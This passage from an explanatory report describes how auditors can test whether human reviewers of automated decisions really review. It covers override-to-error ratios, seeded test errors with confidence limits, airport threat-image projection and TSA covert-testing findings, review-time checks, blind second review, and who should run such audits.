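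A competing House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, could affect what states may require. Its sponsor, Congressman Bob Latta, says in *Latta Introduces Legislation to Safeguard Autonomous Vehicles* that it would make crash data more transparent. FreightWaves reported in *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* that a discussion draft would override state restrictions on automated vehicles. If the final law also stopped states from demanding operating data, California could not require companies to publish the missing counts, and that decision would be left to Congress or NHTSA.

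## Audits that test whether reviewers really review

A company that promises human review can usually show an auditor thousands of approvals, which prove little by themselves. If the software is right 99% of the time, a careful reviewer and one who approves everything without looking will have almost the same record. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs to know which outputs were wrong.

### Comparing overrides with errors

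The cheapest test compares the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, with the software's error rate. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 5% are wrong, and reviewers override 0.2%. That is 500 errors and 20 overrides. Even if every override corrected a real error, the reviewers caught only 4% of the errors:

highest possible catch rate = override rate ÷ error rate = 0.2% ÷ 5% = 4%

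The formula can reveal poor review, but it can't confirm that review is good, because reviewers who made 600 overrides might have caught all 500 errors or none of them. The auditor therefore has to check what the overrides changed. In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, the UK's data protection regulator (ICO) asks organizations to log every override and the reasons for it, which would make this check much quicker.

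Someone other than the reviewers has to measure the error rate. If a company counts only the errors its reviewers reported, the reviewers will appear to have caught every error. The auditor can instead draw a random sample of decisions and have specialists work out the right answers, with enough time and without seeing the software's answers. If the specialists find 20 errors in 400 decisions, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 8%. That range is wide, but the catch rate in the example is under 7% anywhere within it.

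Ghanem writes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. This is fair for someone who has handled thousands of cases, but not for someone who has handled 50, because at an error rate of 1%, 50 cases have about a 60% chance of containing no errors.

The auditor should also sample approvals and refusals separately. The ICO found that employers using automated recruitment may weigh a successful candidate's answers properly but reject a low-scoring one with a click. Suppose a manager spends ten minutes on each of 100 promising applicants and two seconds on each of the other 900. The average is about a minute per applicant, which seems adequate, although nine in ten got no real review.

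### Planting known errors

A *seeded error* is a known mistake that an auditor places in a review queue to measure the catch rate. The hospital in the earlier example assumed that its pharmacists caught 90% of wrong doses, but they caught 5%. An auditor could expose the difference within weeks by adding wrong doses for fictitious patients to the pharmacists' queue.

She would start with mistakes the software has made, and include several kinds, because Beck and colleagues found that people miss some kinds far more often than others. Omissions deserve particular attention. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI reviewing systems on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were pieces of information deleted from a paper. People may miss different things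 than AI systems do, but a pharmacist would also find a missing allergy warning harder to notice than a dose of 5,000 milligrams.

Next, someone else should check that each seeded error is really an error and that it matters. For *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can spot flaws in the design of experiments, human reviewers saw the original and altered designs side by side. They picked the sounder one before learning where the flaw was, then judged whether the flaw was a fair test. Without this check, an auditor may count a pharmacist as careless for approving a dose that many doctors would prescribe.

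The auditor then adds the seeds to the queue on ordinary shifts, without notice and in the same format as real cases. The seeds should be rare. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) split 12 errors per scientific paper across three altered copies, because a single copy with all 12 would have been unrealistic. It also included a clean copy of each paper to count false alarms. The hospital's test also needs correct doses, because a pharmacist who rejected everything would catch every seed.

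A missed seed must not hurt anyone. The auditor keeps a list of the fictitious orders outside the pharmacists' system, and the dispensing system blocks every order on it, whatever the pharmacist decides. The auditor should test the block before adding the first seed. Altering a real patient's order is riskier, because the patient still needs the right dose on time. Afterward, the hospital should delete the seeds from its records so that nobody uses them to treat a patient or train software.

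Finally, the auditor counts the errors that reviewers caught. A reviewer should get credit only for stopping an error or replacing it with the right answer, not for a partial correction like those in Agudo and colleagues' experiment.

### How many seeds are enough

Suppose the pharmacists approve all 20 of the first seeds. If they normally caught 14% of wrong doses, the chance of missing 20 in a row would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the catch rate is below about 14%. For a result with no catches, the general formula is:

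upper limit on the catch rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of seeds)

The same formula gives an upper limit on the miss rate when reviewers catch every seed. For 60 seeds, it is about 5%.

| Seeds caught | What the auditor can say with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | The catch rate is below 14% |
| 12 of 20 | The catch rate is between 36% and 81% |
| 120 of 200 | The catch rate is between 53% and 67% |
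| 60 of 60 | The catch rate is above 95% |

Exposing nominal review therefore takes far fewer seeds than proving that review is good. Twenty misses in a row are enough to reject the hospital's figure of 90%. To show that pharmacists miss less than 5%, the auditor needs about 60 seeds with no misses, or 93 with one miss.

These calculations treat the seeds as separate tests of similar difficulty. They describe the team as a whole, since 60 seeds shared among 20 pharmacists are too few to judge any one of them. An average can also hide very different habits. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI model review AI-written drafts, some with one wrong figure, and gave it a tool for looking up the true numbers. Almost every review checked either nothing or everything. A reviewer allowed one lookup caught about a third of the wrong figures, while one allowed nine caught all of them. The trial did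 not test people, but a hospital team with a 50% catch rate could likewise consist of pharmacists who all check half the doses, or of some who check every dose and others who check none. The hospital would need more seeds per person to find out.

Too many seeds at once would distort the result. Each of the four reviewers in the earlier example encountered two or three errors among 2,500 cases a day. Adding 60 seeds to one reviewer's day would make errors more than 20 times as common, and she would probably start checking more carefully. Spreading the 60 seeds over several months would better show how she reviews on an ordinary day.

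### What airports found

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats for many years. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener flags it and shows her the result. At many airports in the European Union, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Real threats are so rare that screeners tend to miss them, so the frequent fake ones also keep screeners looking.

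Screeners detect about 80% to 90% of these images, according to studies cited in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The rate was 88% at the European airport examined in that paper. Fifty-one screeners there rated 600 of the images, and 34% looked unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. This was true of 65% of images that showed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those that showed it inside a bag.

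Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how many real weapons the screeners would find. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on the planted images also do better on a separate certification test. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend putting more of the images inside cluttered bags. A company that plants test cases in its review queue can check how realistic they are by asking a few reviewers afterward which ones looked fake.

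American airports also use undercover testers who carry dummy weapons through checkpoints, and the results have varied with who ran the test. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Aviation Security* (2016) that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had hired a contractor to repeat its local staff's tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse when the contractor tested them, which suggested that the local tests had overstated their performance. TSA officials suspected that screeners often knew a test was under way. Some smaller airports had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognize.

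TSA then had headquarters staff run the same tests as airport staff. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared the results of more than 15,000 tests over three six-month periods. In every period, headquarters staff recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints than airport staff did, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit for reliable results. The two groups' results for checked baggage agreed well enough. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener told GAO that colleagues often recognized a test because officials hid the weapon in the same bag every time.

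The detection rates are classified, so the public can't tell how large the gap was. But the better-run tests suggest precautions. A separate TSA inspection team chose airports at random and told the local director only just before it began. Because word spreads quickly, it tested several checkpoints at once and then left. It also excluded results from officers who had already seen the same test item. A company could copy most of this by testing all its review teams on the same morning and not reusing a seed on anyone who has seen it.

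An auditor should check how many of the planned test items reached a reviewer, because even a large testing program can have gaps. In 2013 nearly 14% of US airports submitted no threat-image results to TSA's national database, and TSA had switched off threat-image testing on some new machines because of software problems.

GAO also found that TSA's testers were poor at explaining failures. They had to choose from three causes: the officer didn't know the procedure, carried it out badly or didn't consider it important. Headquarters testers told GAO that they picked one by default after ruling out the other two. Similarly, a missed seed shows that an error got through, but finding out why takes other evidence.

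### Review times

The time between opening a case and deciding it is easy to extract from most systems. The auditor should look at the whole distribution, because a few long reviews can raise the average enough to hide hundreds of two-second approvals. She can also compare each time with the minimum a proper check would take. A reviewer who reads 240 words a minute needs five minutes to read a 1,200-word file, so one who approves it after eight seconds did not read it.

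Auditors can also check whether review time rises with difficulty. A reviewer who spends 40 seconds on both a two-page file and a 60-page file is probably not reading either one through. Ghanem suggests comparing the median review time with the time available and tracking how many cases are waiting, since a long queue can explain why reviewers speed up late in the afternoon.

Very short review times can show that no real review took place, but a long time may only mean that the reviewer left the case open while doing something else. Some legitimate checks, such as comparing two codes at Cigna, can be quick, so the auditor should time a few competent people on the actual task before deciding what counts as too fast.

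### First judgments and second reviewers

An auditor can test whether a reviewer defers to the software by hiding the software's answer on a random sample of cases until the reviewer has recorded her own. Suppose the software is wrong in 50 of these cases. One reviewer gets 35 right at first but only 12 after seeing the software's answers. Another gets 12 right both times. Their final scores are the same, but the first reviewer gave up 23 correct answers, while the second needs more training, time or evidence.

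Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer has had mixed results as a remedy for automation bias, but it can still be a good way to measure how well they review. The main drawback is that reviewers know when the answer is hidden and may take more care with those cases, so their first judgments show what they can do rather than what they usually do.

A blind second review finds natural errors, so nobody has to worry about whether they look realistic. Another qualified person decides a random sample of finished cases without seeing the software's answer or the first reviewer's decision, and a third person settles any disagreements. This takes a lot of time when errors are rare. At an error rate of 1%, 1,000 second reviews of ten minutes each take 167 hours and find about ten errors, whereas 60 seeds provide 60 errors at once.

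The second reviewer will miss some errors too. If both reviewers tend to miss the same ones, the audit doesn't count those errors, and the first reviewer's catch rate looks better than it is. The two methods work best together because blind review shows what the software's real mistakes look like, and the auditor can then build seeds that resemble them. If reviewers catch 80% of the seeds but only 30% of the natural errors, the seeds are too easy.

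### Whether a rejection stops anything

A reviewer can detect every error and still make no difference if the payment or letter goes out before anyone acts on her decision. The auditor should have reviewers reject some test cases and trace each one to its final outcome. For the hospital, this means checking whether a rejected order still reaches the dispensing machine and how long the rejection takes to arrive. A rejection that arrives after ten minutes is useless if the nurse gives the drug after five. Ghanem recommends regular drills that record the time needed to halt a system.

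The auditor should also check what happens to real overrides. If managers reverse most of them, or if reviewers who override often lose shifts, the reviewers' power to reject is mostly nominal. Some reversals are reasonable, and the ICO wants organizations to be able to correct a single "rogue" reviewer. Sampling the reversed overrides would show whether the reviewers or their managers were usually right.

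### How an audit can make review worse

Reviewers who know about the seeded test cases may learn to look for them instead of for real errors. Ghanem advises keeping test cases secret and changing them regularly. Organizations can still tell reviewers that the testing program exists. Airport screeners, for example, know that some images are planted.

Targets for overrides do more damage. Suppose a company sets reviewers a target of overriding 3% of decisions, but its software is wrong in only 1%. Someone who reviews 1,000 decisions, ten of them wrong, must override 30, and so must change at least 20 correct ones. A target for the catch rate on seeds is safer if the company also counts false alarms.

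Timing every click and recording every screen also burdens workers, many of whom have little say over their workload. Testing can affect performance too. TSA changed its annual certification exams after officers said parts of them caused unnecessary anxiety that hurt their results. Auditors can reduce the burden by sampling instead of recording everything, and by reporting results for teams before individuals. If a whole team catches 5% of seeds with 8.6 seconds per case, disciplining its members would be unfair and probably wouldn't help.

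A bad result may instead be a reason to stop reviewing every case. Ghanem hypothesizes that when volume is high, careful checks on a sample will catch more errors than approval of each action. Whether they do seems to depend on how the sample is chosen. The four reviewers can properly check 720 of their 10,000 daily cases. If they catch 80% of the errors in a random 720, they catch only about 6% of all errors, hardly better than the hospital's pharmacists. If software can pick 720 cases that contain half the errors, reviewers working at the same rate catch 40% of all errors. Random checks are still worth keeping because they measure the error rate, but they can't protect most of the people whose cases go unchecked.

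### Who should run the audit

The TSA results are a good argument against letting the reviewers' own managers run these tests. Managers benefit from a high score and may warn reviewers without meaning to. The software vendor also benefits from a high score if it has promised customers that people will catch the software's mistakes. The auditor should report to someone above both the reviewers and the team that runs the software, and her pay should not depend on the result.

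A company's own staff can run most of the tests if an independent auditor repeats a random share, as TSA's headquarters did. A large gap between the two sets of results would show that the internal tests are too easy or not secret enough. At TSA the gap narrowed after headquarters began comparing results, though it was still too large in early 2018.

The auditor needs to see the software's original outputs, every reviewer's decision and its timing, and the final outcome of each case. She also needs permission to add seeds and to block them before they take effect. If another firm supplies the reviewers, the contract has to give her the same access there, since the ICO expects organizations to check outsourced reviews too. For medical or financial files, she can often work inside the company's systems without taking copies.

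*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found no shared measures of it. It also found that most proposed safeguards, including human oversight, were supported by argument rather than measurement. Without shared measures, a company can choose whichever number makes its reviewers look best. To make audits comparable, the auditor should publish the number of seeds of each kind, how many the reviewers caught, how many correct outputs they rejected, and how much time they had per case. The seeds should stay secret while in use, but another auditor should be able to inspect them, because a catch rate of 95% means little if every seed was as obvious as a dose a hundred times too high.
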